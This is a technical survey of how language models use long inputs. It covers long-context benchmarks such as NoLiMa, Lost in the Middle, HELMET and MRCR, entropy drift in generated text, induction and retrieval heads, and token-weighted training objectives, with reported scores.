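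The input for one of the counting tasks began with a worked example. With 128,000 tokens of input, more than 80 per cent of Yi's output was a copy of that example, which never happened with short inputs. Yi was using distant text, but in a way that gave the wrong answer. Mistral 7B sometimes answered with common English words such as "the", without counting the words in the input. On question answering, Yi's accuracy fell towards the level it reached with no documents.

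Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that RULER gives one score per length, so readers can't see whether the needle's position affected the result. They also had no evidence that performance on its artificial tasks predicts performance on real ones. They recommend RULER as a convenient check on behaviour, not as a replacement for realistic tests.

### Questions that share no words with the needle

A model can pass most needle tests by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed that shortcut. One of its needles states that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The two sentences share no informative words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to connect them. A harder version asks about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden, which adds a second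 step.

This design creates a problem, because a model that doesn't know where the opera house is will fail at any input length. Modarressi and colleagues therefore first gave each model the same questions with very short inputs and used the result as its base score. GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3 per cent, so it knew the facts and could make the connection. With 32,000 tokens of input, its accuracy fell to 69.7 per cent. Most of the other models lost more than half of their base score at that length, though all had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens.

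Modarressi and colleagues made the questions much easier by rewording them to repeat the needle's words. They suggest that attention has more trouble finding the relevant passage in a long text when no words match. For example, the query for "Dresden" has to give a high score to the key for "Semper Opera House".

More recent small models have the same weakness. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests two of Alibaba's open Qwen models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task whose questions can share words with the relevant passage.

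| Test and model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| NoLiMa, Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Question answering, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Question answering, Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

When the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B each lost about a tenth of their question-answering score. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost about half of its score and Qwen3-4B lost 87 per cent. A developer who ran only the question-answering task would conclude that the two models handle 32,000 tokens about equally well.

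The NoLiMa scores are already low at 4,000 tokens, perhaps partly because the models don't know the facts. But missing knowledge can't fully explain Qwen2.5-7B's score at that length. Changing the position encoding doesn't add knowledge of geography, yet the paper's own method, which adjusts RoPE according to the question, raised that score from 36.7 to 56.5 per cent.

A model could also name the right character by luck, since a story has only so many characters. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore adapts NoLiMa so that the model must both answer the question and cite the needle that supports its answer, with inputs of up to one million characters. In one version, a second needle contradicts common knowledge. A sentence placing the opera house in another city would do this. A model that answers according to the second needle must be relying on the text rather than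 on what it learned in training. This resembles the test of changing "Anselm" to "Edmund" on page 1.

### Moving the answer

The tests so far vary the length of the input, but *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) kept the length fixed and varied the position of the answer within the input.

"Lost in the Middle" tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. For each question, the model received 10, 20 or 30 short passages. Exactly one contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant passages that could be found without it. The passage with the answer was placed first, last or somewhere in between. A model that used its whole input equally well would score the same wherever that passage appeared.

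The models were most accurate when the useful passage was at the very beginning or end of the input, and least accurate when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could differ by more than 20 percentage points between the best and worst positions.

Liu and colleagues also measured two baselines for interpreting these scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1 per cent of the questions correctly from memory, without any passages, and 88.3 per cent when given only the useful passage. A score of 72 per cent would therefore be only about halfway between ignoring the text and using it fully. When the useful passage was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, the model did worse than it had with none.

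A longer context window didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo. On inputs that fitted into both windows, the 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions had almost identical results at every position.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the difficulty lay in understanding the passages by replacing them with pairs of long random codes. The model received the first code of one pair and had to return the second. This needs no knowledge or reasoning, but several models still did worst on pairs in the middle of the list. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 were nearly perfect. The other models also became nearly perfect when the request appeared before the list as well as after it. In most language models, a token's representation can depend only on the text before it, so a request at the end cannot affect how the model processes the list. Repeating the request hardly affected the U-shape on the Wikipedia questions,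 so that pattern must have another cause as well.

The inputs in the Wikipedia test were only a few thousand tokens long and the models are obsolete, so the size of the effect in 2023 is weak evidence about current systems. The design is still useful because an average over positions can hide that a model never uses the middle of its input. Liu and colleagues propose judging models by the difference between their performance at the best and worst positions.

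They also found the U-shape in models that had not yet been instruction-tuned, so the later stages of training did not create it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the U-shape to long-context training that doesn't emphasise that any position may hold crucial information.

### Separating length from difficulty

Some models fail a long-context test because they can't do the task at any length. RULER's effective length, the longest input at which a model reaches a threshold of 85.6 per cent, doesn't distinguish these models from ones that fail only on long inputs. LWM 7B lost 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 30, but LWM 7B appears to have no useful context by this measure because it never reaches the threshold.

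Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, propose a correction called LongScore. They first measure a model's base ability, which is its average score on the same kind of task with 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens of input. These lengths fall within the range that most models see in ordinary pretraining. The LongScore at a longer length is then the relative change from that base:

LongScore = (score at the longer length − base ability) / base ability

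Suppose that model A scores 80 on short inputs and 60 on long ones, while model B scores 60 and 54.

| | Short inputs | Long inputs | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | (60 − 80) / 80 = −25% |
| Model B | 60 | 54 | (54 − 60) / 60 = −10% |

Model A scores higher on long inputs, but model B keeps more of its ability as the input grows. For a developer comparing methods of context extension, B's LongScore is the relevant figure. B's method might do even better on a stronger base model. But a lawyer who needs answers about a long contract should still choose A, which gets 60% of questions right, compared with 54% for B.

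The correction changes rankings in practice. Yang and colleagues tested four open models on eight tasks, including retrieval, question answering and summarising, with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base ability | Average on long inputs | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
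| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The ordinary averages rank the four models in the same order as their base ability, so the long inputs did not change the ranking. By LongScore, Llama 3.1 8B comes first and the largest Qwen model comes last. One likely reason is that Llama 3.1's developers built it for a window of 128,000 tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues used YaRN to extend the Qwen models' window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000.

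Yang and colleagues warn that LongScore is unreliable when base ability is low. A model that goes from 4 to 5 correct answers in 100 gains 25 per cent, probably by chance. Even at higher scores, testing 100 examples per task and length leaves a standard error of up to five points. On one retrieval task, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to do 28 per cent better with 64,000 tokens than with short inputs. LongScore also doesn't correct for guessing. If a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80 per cent to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, its LongScore is −69 per cent, even though it has lost all the ability the test measures.

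An average over lengths can also hide the length at which a model fails. Yang and colleagues compared linear scaling with NTK, two of the methods in Lu and colleagues' study. Linear scaling scored slightly higher at each of the first four lengths, which started at 8,000 tokens. At the longest length, its score fell from 17.7 to 0.4, while NTK's fell from 17.2 to 12.9. NTK's higher average comes entirely from that last length, which matters only to users who need inputs that long.

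Yang and colleagues also discard questions that a model can answer without any text. One example asks whose collapse led to the founding of the ancient kingdom that was at war with Minyue in 135 BC. The model they tried correctly named the Qin dynasty without reading the passage. If such questions stayed in the test, a model that had memorised more history would appear to use context better.

A model may do worse when the input is long, even if it knows the facts and finds the right passage. The 2025 paper *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* states this finding in its title. If the finding is correct, a needle test overestimates how well a model will do on tasks that require reasoning about the text it finds.

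### Realistic tasks

Developers run needle tests because they are cheap, and hope that the results predict performance on real work. *HELMET* (2024) examines whether they do. It is the collection that Bertsch and colleagues later used to compare the OlmPool models, and it covers seven kinds of task:

- finding facts in artificial text, including versions of the needle test
- answering questions from passages that a search system has retrieved
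- writing answers that cite their sources
- putting passages in order of relevance
- learning to classify text from a large number of examples in the input
- answering questions about a long document
- summarising long documents

The tester can set the length of the input, up to 128,000 tokens. Another language model scores long answers and summaries, because counting the words they share with a reference answer is a poor measure of quality.

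The study ranked 35 models by their scores on artificial tests and on realistic tasks, then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. At 128,000 tokens, none of the artificial tests reached an average rank correlation of 0.8 with the realistic tasks. With five models, for example, swapping the first with the second and the third with the fourth gives a rank correlation of 0.8. An artificial test can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is unreliable for choosing between two similar models, which developers usually have to do.

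The simple needle test also does little to distinguish most of the models, because their scores were perfect or nearly perfect. Harder versions with many similar needles better predicted performance on realistic tasks. Questions over retrieved passages predicted it better still, and *HELMET* recommends them for quick checks during development.

Scores on the realistic tasks didn't correlate closely with each other either. A model that is good at summarising may be mediocre at ordering passages, and no single score measures both. "Long-context ability" therefore covers several abilities, and developers should test the ones their users need.

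HELMET also gives an example of two models that differ only on long inputs. In the figures that Yang and colleagues reproduce, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.6 and 59.5 on the shortest inputs. At 128,000 tokens, Flash scored 50.7 and Pro 54.1.

In realistic tests, the tester can't easily control where the evidence is or how much of it the model needs, and a model may remember a published document from training. *One Thousand and One Pairs* deals with these problems by using recent novels. People who had read each book wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, judged 55.8 per cent of the pairs correctly. Models did better on claims that a single sentence could settle than on claims that required considering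 the whole book.

Such a test comes closest to what a reader of the novel about Anselm would want from a model. But it requires people to read whole books, and the books don't stay new, so a developer who wants to test a model every few days during training can't rely on it alone.

### Current models

OpenAI now reports long-context scores on MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), a harder version of the needle test. The input is a long artificial conversation in which the user asks for many short pieces of writing. Some requests, such as one for a poem about tapirs, are repeated word for word and get a different response each time. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of these responses, for example the third poem about tapirs. In the eight-needle version, the same request appears eight times, so the model has to tell the eight poems apart and keep track of their order as well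 as find the word "tapirs".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these results for the second version of the test:

| Length of input (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Even the shorter range covers at least three times the length of the 80,000-token novel. Sol, the older model, lost about a fifth of its score from the shorter range to the longer one, while Astra lost less than 4 per cent. At least one company's best model therefore scores close to the maximum on this kind of retrieval. OpenAI took these measurements itself, using whichever reasoning effort gave the best score, and the announcement gives no figures for rival models on this test.

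The online publication Aigazine reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 per cent on MRCR with one million tokens, compared with about 18.5 per cent for earlier versions. This figure is secondhand and may not come from the same setting as OpenAI's. Opus 4.6 is also older than any of the Claude models that OpenAI compares with Astra on other tests. Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model either, since the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra as its successor on the page *GPT-6 Astra*.

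MRCR still allows word matching up to a point, because the final request repeats words from the earlier ones. A model could therefore do well on it and badly on questions like those in NoLiMa. The Qwen models that did badly on NoLiMa have only four and seven billion parameters, so their scores can't be used to estimate Astra's. MRCR also doesn't require a model to combine information from many places, but GraphWalks does. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) lists GraphWalks as a test of multi-step reasoning. The input is filled with the connections of a network, and the model must find which points can be reached from a given starting point. Astra's announcement has no GraphWalks score, and MRCR is the only test in its long-context section.

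In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in its context window. If it recalls a requirement from the previous day, it may have looked the requirement up, so this isn't evidence that the model can use a million tokens in its window.

These scores don't show what next-token training alone taught the models. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a model directly to find the third poem about tapirs. Astra's score is therefore compatible with all three views of the loss. Pretraining may have taught the model to use distant text, or it may have given it only a partial ability that later training strengthened.

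To isolate the effect of next-token training, researchers have to test models before post-training. Bertsch and colleagues come closest to doing this. They tested the OlmPool models immediately after context extension and still found large differences in HELMET scores.

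## What generated text and a model's internals show about memory

A question-and-answer test covers only the facts that the tester thought to ask about. Researchers can also look for context use by comparing a model's long generated passages with human writing, or by examining the network's internal calculations as it processes text.

### Uncertainty in long outputs

A language model generates text by sampling each token from its predicted probabilities and adding it to the input. The entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and the average of this entropy over a long output is the entropy rate. If the model had learned the true probabilities of human text, its entropy rate would equal its loss on human text.

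Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared the two quantities for four models in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They gave each model a passage of real text, let it continue for 700 words and measured its entropy at that point. The table expresses this entropy as a perplexity.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | After 700 words of its own text | Rise |
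|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | *Wall Street Journal* | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.68 bits |
| Larger LSTM | news | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.73 bits |
| Transformer | news | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.30 bits |
| GPT-2 | web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 | 1.37 bits |

GPT-2 had the best perplexity on human text and the largest rise.

Because a model trains only on real text, each odd choice in its own output makes its input less like its training text. Braverman and colleagues prove that this can happen even when a model has a low loss. Their example is a model that predicts perfectly, except that at every token it has a small chance of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the model's loss on human text is only about 0.0014 bits per token above the minimum. Yet 63 per cent of its 1,000-token outputs will have switched to random words by the end.

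Rising entropy shows that long outputs go wrong, but it doesn't show that the model has forgotten distant text. A model can also forget without any rise in entropy, for example by confidently calling a character's brother "John" on page 200 when he had a different name earlier.

Braverman and colleagues also propose a correction. They raise the model's probability for each whole text to the power 1 + α, rescale the results to sum to one, and choose the α that gives the lowest loss on human text. At that α, the entropy rate of the corrected model's text equals its loss on human text. The correction can't increase this loss, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

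The rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, so they use an approximation that looks one word ahead. It lowers the probability of words that would leave the model more uncertain about the word after them. This version can't raise the loss either if α is chosen in the same way. On the smaller LSTM, it lowered the perplexity of long outputs by almost 20 points.

### Drift in newer models

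In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the comparison with four families of open models, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own text kept rising.

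Larger models were not much better at prose. The gap between entropy and loss shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so making a model 100 times larger reduces the gap by about 21 per cent for prose and 75 per cent for code. The two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster on prose, with exponents around −0.13.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words cause the drift. A model may write a word that appeared only once in its training data without having learned how to continue from it. In their simplified analysis, a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^a, and the chance of writing such a word after m training examples falls as m^(1/a − 1). For prose, a is close to 1, so more data hardly reduces this chance. For code, a is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, close to the measured value. Three datasets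 are too few to establish the relationship.

These results concern models before post-training. Instruction tuning lowers the entropy of a model's outputs, and Cao and colleagues found that in the largest tuned models this entropy was lower than the loss. This helps explain why assistants can write long, coherent answers, but tuning also raised the loss on human text and made outputs less varied. Sampling less randomly has the same drawbacks. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) addresses this problem, starting from the same proof that a small loss gives little control over long outputs.

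### A definition of a model's memory

Braverman and colleagues also define memory in a way that doesn't depend on a particular task. The mutual information in earlier sections measured how much distant text reveals about the real next token. They replace the real token with Ŵ, a token drawn from the model's own prediction. The model's memory beyond the last τ words is then

I_τ = H(Ŵ | last τ words) − H(Ŵ | all preceding words)

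A model's memory beyond τ words is the mutual information between its prediction and the text more than τ words back, given the last τ words. Suppose the last τ words are page 199 of a novel, and the next word is the brother's name. Of all the novels with this same page 199, half name him Anselm on page 1 and half name him Edmund. A model that always predicts the right name has a memory of one bit at that point, because we need page 1 to know which name it will predict. A model that gives each name a probability of 1/2 in every novel has a memory of zero.

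A model that always predicts the wrong one of the two names would also have a memory of one bit. The definition therefore measures how much a model uses the context, not how well.

Calculating I_τ exactly would require many texts that share the same last τ words but differ before them, and real collections rarely contain any. Braverman and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit by training a second network that sees only the last τ words and using its loss in place of the first entropy. For the smaller LSTM, the limit was 0.89 bits for text more than five words back, 0.61 bits for ten words and 0.31 bits for thirty. The true values may be much lower, because any weakness in the second network raises the limit. Thirty words is also far too short a distance to support conclusions about long documents.

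### Cells that track quotations

Researchers can also find out what a network remembers by looking at the numbers it stores. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the source code of the Linux operating system. They then coloured each character according to the value of a single memory cell.

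Most networks of this kind are hard to interpret, but some cells followed obvious patterns. One switched on at an opening quotation mark and off at the closing one. Another started each line at a high value and fell with every character, so its value showed how much of the line had passed. In the Linux code, other cells responded to comments or to how deeply a line was indented.

Training used truncated backpropagation, which carried errors back only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on throughout a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then worked on longer ones. The cell's behavior is direct evidence that a network can track something over more than twice the distance its training signal spans. But 230 characters is only about 40 words, and tracking whether a quotation is still open is much easier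 than remembering a name.

The same networks were poor at reusing names. In a sentence such as "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", a network that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" almost always failed in the same way on the second.

Most of the improvement from making these small networks larger didn't require distant text. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever the correct character had a probability below 1/2. On *War and Peace*, their best network made about 44,000 fewer errors than one with one twenty-sixth as many parameters. A set of simple predictors that saw at most the last nine characters could have corrected 81 per cent of those 44,000 errors.

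### Stored information and used information

The quotation cell shows that the network stores whether a quotation is open, but it doesn't show that the network uses this cell to predict the closing mark. The network might use nearby punctuation instead. Similarly, a researcher might find the name "Anselm" in a model's internal state on page 200, even though the model then writes "John".

Karpathy and colleagues compared the probability their LSTM gave to each closing brace in the Linux code with that given by a predictor limited to the last 20 characters. The LSTM had a clear advantage when the opening brace was up to 60 characters back, and the advantage slowly shrank after that. So the network used information from more than 20 characters back. The test doesn't identify which cells carried that information, and the researchers didn't switch any cells off.

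Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular component by switching it off and measuring how the predictions change, a method called ablation. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a way to ablate attention heads, the attention calculations that run side by side in each layer of a transformer. The researchers leave a head's attention weights unchanged but set its output to zero, so nothing it retrieves reaches the prediction. As a control, they also switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads, because damage to any part of a network might make its predictions worse.

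*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests both whether models hold information about context and whether they use it. The researchers gave models sequences in which a hidden context determined which token followed which. From the activity of certain attention heads, they could identify the context with more than 85 per cent accuracy, so the information was present. Switching off those heads made the models' predictions worse, while switching off random heads did much less harm. The models must therefore have used at least some of what these heads stored or passed on.

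Ablation can still make a head seem more or less important than it is. Removing a head puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the network may fail for reasons unrelated to the head's usual role. One remedy is to replace values with their average instead of with zeros, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses both methods. Removing a head may also do no harm because other heads take over, even if the head normally matters. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) infers from its ablations that models can compensate for some missing heads in tasks where the repetition is semantic.

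### Induction heads

Transformers have a mechanism for the kind of repetition that Karpathy and colleagues' networks failed at. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers produce it. The first head adds to each token information about the token before it, so "Anselm" on page 1 is marked as following "brother". When the model reaches "brother" on page 200, the second head, called the induction head, attends to the token that followed the earlier "brother", which is "Anselm", and raises the probability of that name.

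The rule works for any pair of tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training. It can also cause errors. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". A model became worse at predicting "Potter" after it developed induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, measure the effect of context with a simple score:

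in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

In-context learning here means any fall in loss as a model reads more text, though the term often refers only to learning a task from examples. Early in training, the in-context learning score was below 0.22 bits. Between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose abruptly to about 0.58 bits and stayed there. Induction heads appeared over the same period, and the average training loss showed a visible bump.

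A common cause could explain this timing, so the team ran two further tests. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't combine two heads in sequence, and its score never rose much. In the first test, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could match the preceding token, and the one-layer model's score rose too. In the second, they switched off heads in small models. In those made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The team didn't switch off heads in its larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence there is only a correlation.

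Later work complicates the claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function-vector heads, which pass on a summary of the task shown in the examples. Some heads do both, so the researchers left those on when they switched off each kind. They conclude that models learn tasks from examples mainly through function-vector heads.

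Which heads matter more seems to depend on what the researcher measures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) switches off 9 per cent of heads and records the rise in loss at each position of a 4,096-token input. The harm from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. By the later positions, induction heads mattered more in two of the three models, one that gained layers during training and one that ran some layers twice. Removing function-vector heads did more damage to learning from examples in all three models, but induction heads may still matter more for predicting ordinary text from a longer context, at least up to 4,096 tokens.

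### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts over longer distances. They ran about 600 needle tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Each time the model wrote a token of the needle, they checked whether a head gave its greatest attention weight to that token in the original needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that passed this check.

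In every model, only about 3 to 6 per cent of attention heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, accuracy on the needle test fell below 50 per cent in all the models. Switching off random heads reduced accuracy much less.

The models could still write fluently without these heads. Asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco, one suggested going to the beach, although the answer in the needle was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With fewer heads turned off, models often recovered only part of the needle. Turning off heads also lowered Mistral 7B's score on questions about recent news articles, by 9.2 per cent in one comparison and 23.1 per cent in another. Performance barely changed on questions that the model could answer from memory.

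Retrieval heads also appeared before context extension. Llama 2 7B has a window of only 4,096 tokens, but its heads' retrieval scores closely matched those of a version extended to 80,000 tokens. The correlation between base models and their later versions was above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated families. This supports part of the pretraining view because next-token training on short texts had already produced a mechanism that the model later used at long range. It may also help explain why context extension needs so little data.

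The retrieval score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that this can miss heads that find a relevant passage when the answer paraphrases it. A head that connects "Dresden" with "Semper Opera House", as NoLiMa requires, might score zero. The paper instead selects heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant text, and *DySCO* (2026) uses this method for realistic tasks. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies the active heads at each token the model writes instead of using a fixed list. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that only the strongest heads, 12 in the extended Llama 2 7B, were active in every context.

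### Comparing models by their internals

A model's attention can help explain why it gave a wrong answer, which a task score can't do. Wu and colleagues found that when a model copied the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the input. When the model invented an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, where excess attention tends to go. A developer might address the first problem by training the model on similar-looking passages, and the second by changing how it handles long inputs.

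These methods are much less useful for ranking models. The in-context learning score was about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Measuring up to the 8,192nd token instead of the 500th made little difference. Olsson and colleagues point out that the same reduction in loss is probably harder to achieve when the loss starts lower, so models with equal scores may differ in ability.

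A model with no memory can even score better on the entropy check. Braverman and colleagues note that a predictor that ignores all preceding words doesn't drift, because its mistakes can't affect what it writes next. Retrieval heads haven't reliably separated strong models from weak ones either. In OlmPool, they looked similar across models with very different HELMET scores.

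## Whether a changed objective or changed data improves the use of context

Developers can test explanations for poor context use by changing one part of training at a time. If giving key tokens more weight in the loss improves long-context ability, the unweighted average gave them too little. If longer or better-chosen documents are enough under the same loss, the data was the limit. If neither change is enough, the architecture or the optimisation is a more likely cause. These tests are informative only if everything else stays the same, which few published comparisons fully achieve.

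### Giving key tokens more weight

Fang and colleagues, who introduced LongPPL, also built a training objective from the same comparison of long and short contexts. They call it LongCE, for long-context cross-entropy. It multiplies the penalty on each token by a weight:

weight = min( p(token | all preceding text) / p(token | last K tokens), γ )

In their experiments, K is 4,096 and γ is 5. A token's weight is 2 if distant text makes it twice as probable, and 1, as in ordinary training, if distant text makes no difference. The cap γ keeps a few extreme tokens from making training unstable.

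The sentence about the heroine's brother illustrates the effect, assuming a context window long enough to include page 1:

| Token | Probability with page 1 | Probability without page 1 | Weight | Penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| brother | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Anselm | 1/8 | 1/1024 | 5 (128 before the cap) | 3 bits | 15 bits |

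"Anselm" accounts for half of the ordinary penalty and 83 per cent of the weighted one, so training with the weighted penalty puts much more emphasis on predicting the name.

The model calculates these weights itself during training, so they change as it learns. It processes each text once in full and once in short overlapping pieces, which hide everything more than about 5,000 tokens back. This avoids the need for a separate evaluator, but it means LongCE can only strengthen a use of distant text that the model has already started to learn. A model that hasn't begun to use page 1 gives "Anselm" a probability of 1/1024 both times, so the weight is 1 and the name gets no extra emphasis.

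Fang and colleagues extended the context of three models to 32,000 tokens by training them for 200 steps on either old books or scientific papers. Each pair of runs used the same base model, text, position encoding and number of steps. The table lists the score with ordinary loss first and the score with LongCE second.

| Model and training text | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, books | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
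| Llama 2 7B, books, linear scaling | 25.4 → 25.8 | 26 → 42 | 35.7 → 36.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, papers | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B, papers | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |

LongCE did better in every row, though some gains are tiny. Every LongEval score is an even number, as it would be if the test had 50 questions, so a two-point gain may be just one more correct answer. LongCE didn't harm performance on short tasks. On six common tests, both versions of the first model averaged 36.9, slightly below the original Llama 2's 38.6.

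The comparison didn't hold compute fixed. For the first model, 200 steps took 7 hours with ordinary loss and 12.5 hours with LongCE, which needs a second pass over the text. It is fairer to compare 200 ordinary steps with 100 steps of LongCE, which would take a little over 6 hours. LongCE still scores higher for the first model, with 48.3 against 42.7 on RULER and 46 against 24 on LongEval. With linear scaling, it still leads on LongEval but falls slightly behind on LongBench and RULER.

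These runs were also very short. With 64 sequences per step, the first model saw about 0.4 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion in OlmPool's standard context extension. That model's RULER score was still rising under ordinary loss when training stopped. LongCE might therefore only speed up learning that ordinary training would eventually produce, which would help developers but would not be evidence against the pretraining view.

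### Weighting with more data and a stronger model

Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, tested similar weights with about two billion tokens of books. They extended Llama 3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Their score for each token is

score = | log p(token | short context) − log p(token | long context) |

Helm and colleagues give the example of a passage in *One Hundred Years of Solitude* where the character Melquíades returns after 10,000 tokens without a mention. A model that sees far enough back predicts the start of his name better than one that doesn't, so the name gets a high score. Because the score uses an absolute value, a token also scores highly when the short-context model predicts it better. Helm and colleagues consider such tokens worth learning, because the short-context model's better predictions show that they are predictable.

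Two methods turned the scores into weights. One gives every token some weight and high-scoring tokens more. The other trains only on the highest-scoring 20 or 40 per cent of tokens. The scores came either from the model being trained or from a frozen copy of the original Llama 3. MMLU, in the first column, is a collection of exam questions with short inputs.

| Weights | Source of scores | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
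|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Gradual | model under training | 62.9 | 45.1 | 90.1 |
| Gradual | frozen original | 63.1 | 43.9 | 90.3 |
| Top 20% only | model under training | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Top 40% only | frozen original | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |

All five runs used the same base model, books and training settings, though scoring the tokens took extra compute. The gains on RULER are about half a point or less, much smaller than those from LongCE, perhaps because the equal-weights model was already good. Gains this small could also be due to chance differences between training runs.

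The run with the best LongBench score also had the worst MMLU score. The long and short contexts are identical for the first 8,000 tokens of each sequence, so a model that scores its own training tokens gives each of those tokens a score of zero. Training only on high-scoring tokens therefore excludes every token with a short context. A frozen scorer avoids this because it differs from the model being trained even when both are given the same text.

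Another variant selected only tokens that distant text made easier to predict. It scored 85.3 on RULER, 43.8 on LongBench and 59.3 on MMLU, all worse than equal weights, which suggests that the tokens that need distant text are not the only ones that matter. Helm and colleagues explain that many of the selected tokens gained only slightly from the longer context, and that the selection left out tokens the model still had to learn. LongCE avoids leaving out such tokens because it keeps the weight of most other tokens near 1.

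### Longer documents under the same loss

Helm and colleagues also changed the training text while weighting all tokens equally. An earlier recipe by Fu and colleagues builds 32,000-token sequences from a general collection in which long documents appear more often than usual. Most of these sequences contained two unrelated documents, so few dependencies could span more than about 16,000 tokens. A model trained on them scored 37.4 on LongBench, while one trained on continuous stretches of books scored 44.4. That gap is more than three times the largest gain from changing the token weights. Continuous 32,000-token sequences from a web collection worked about as well as books, which suggests that continuity mattered more than the other differences between books and web text.

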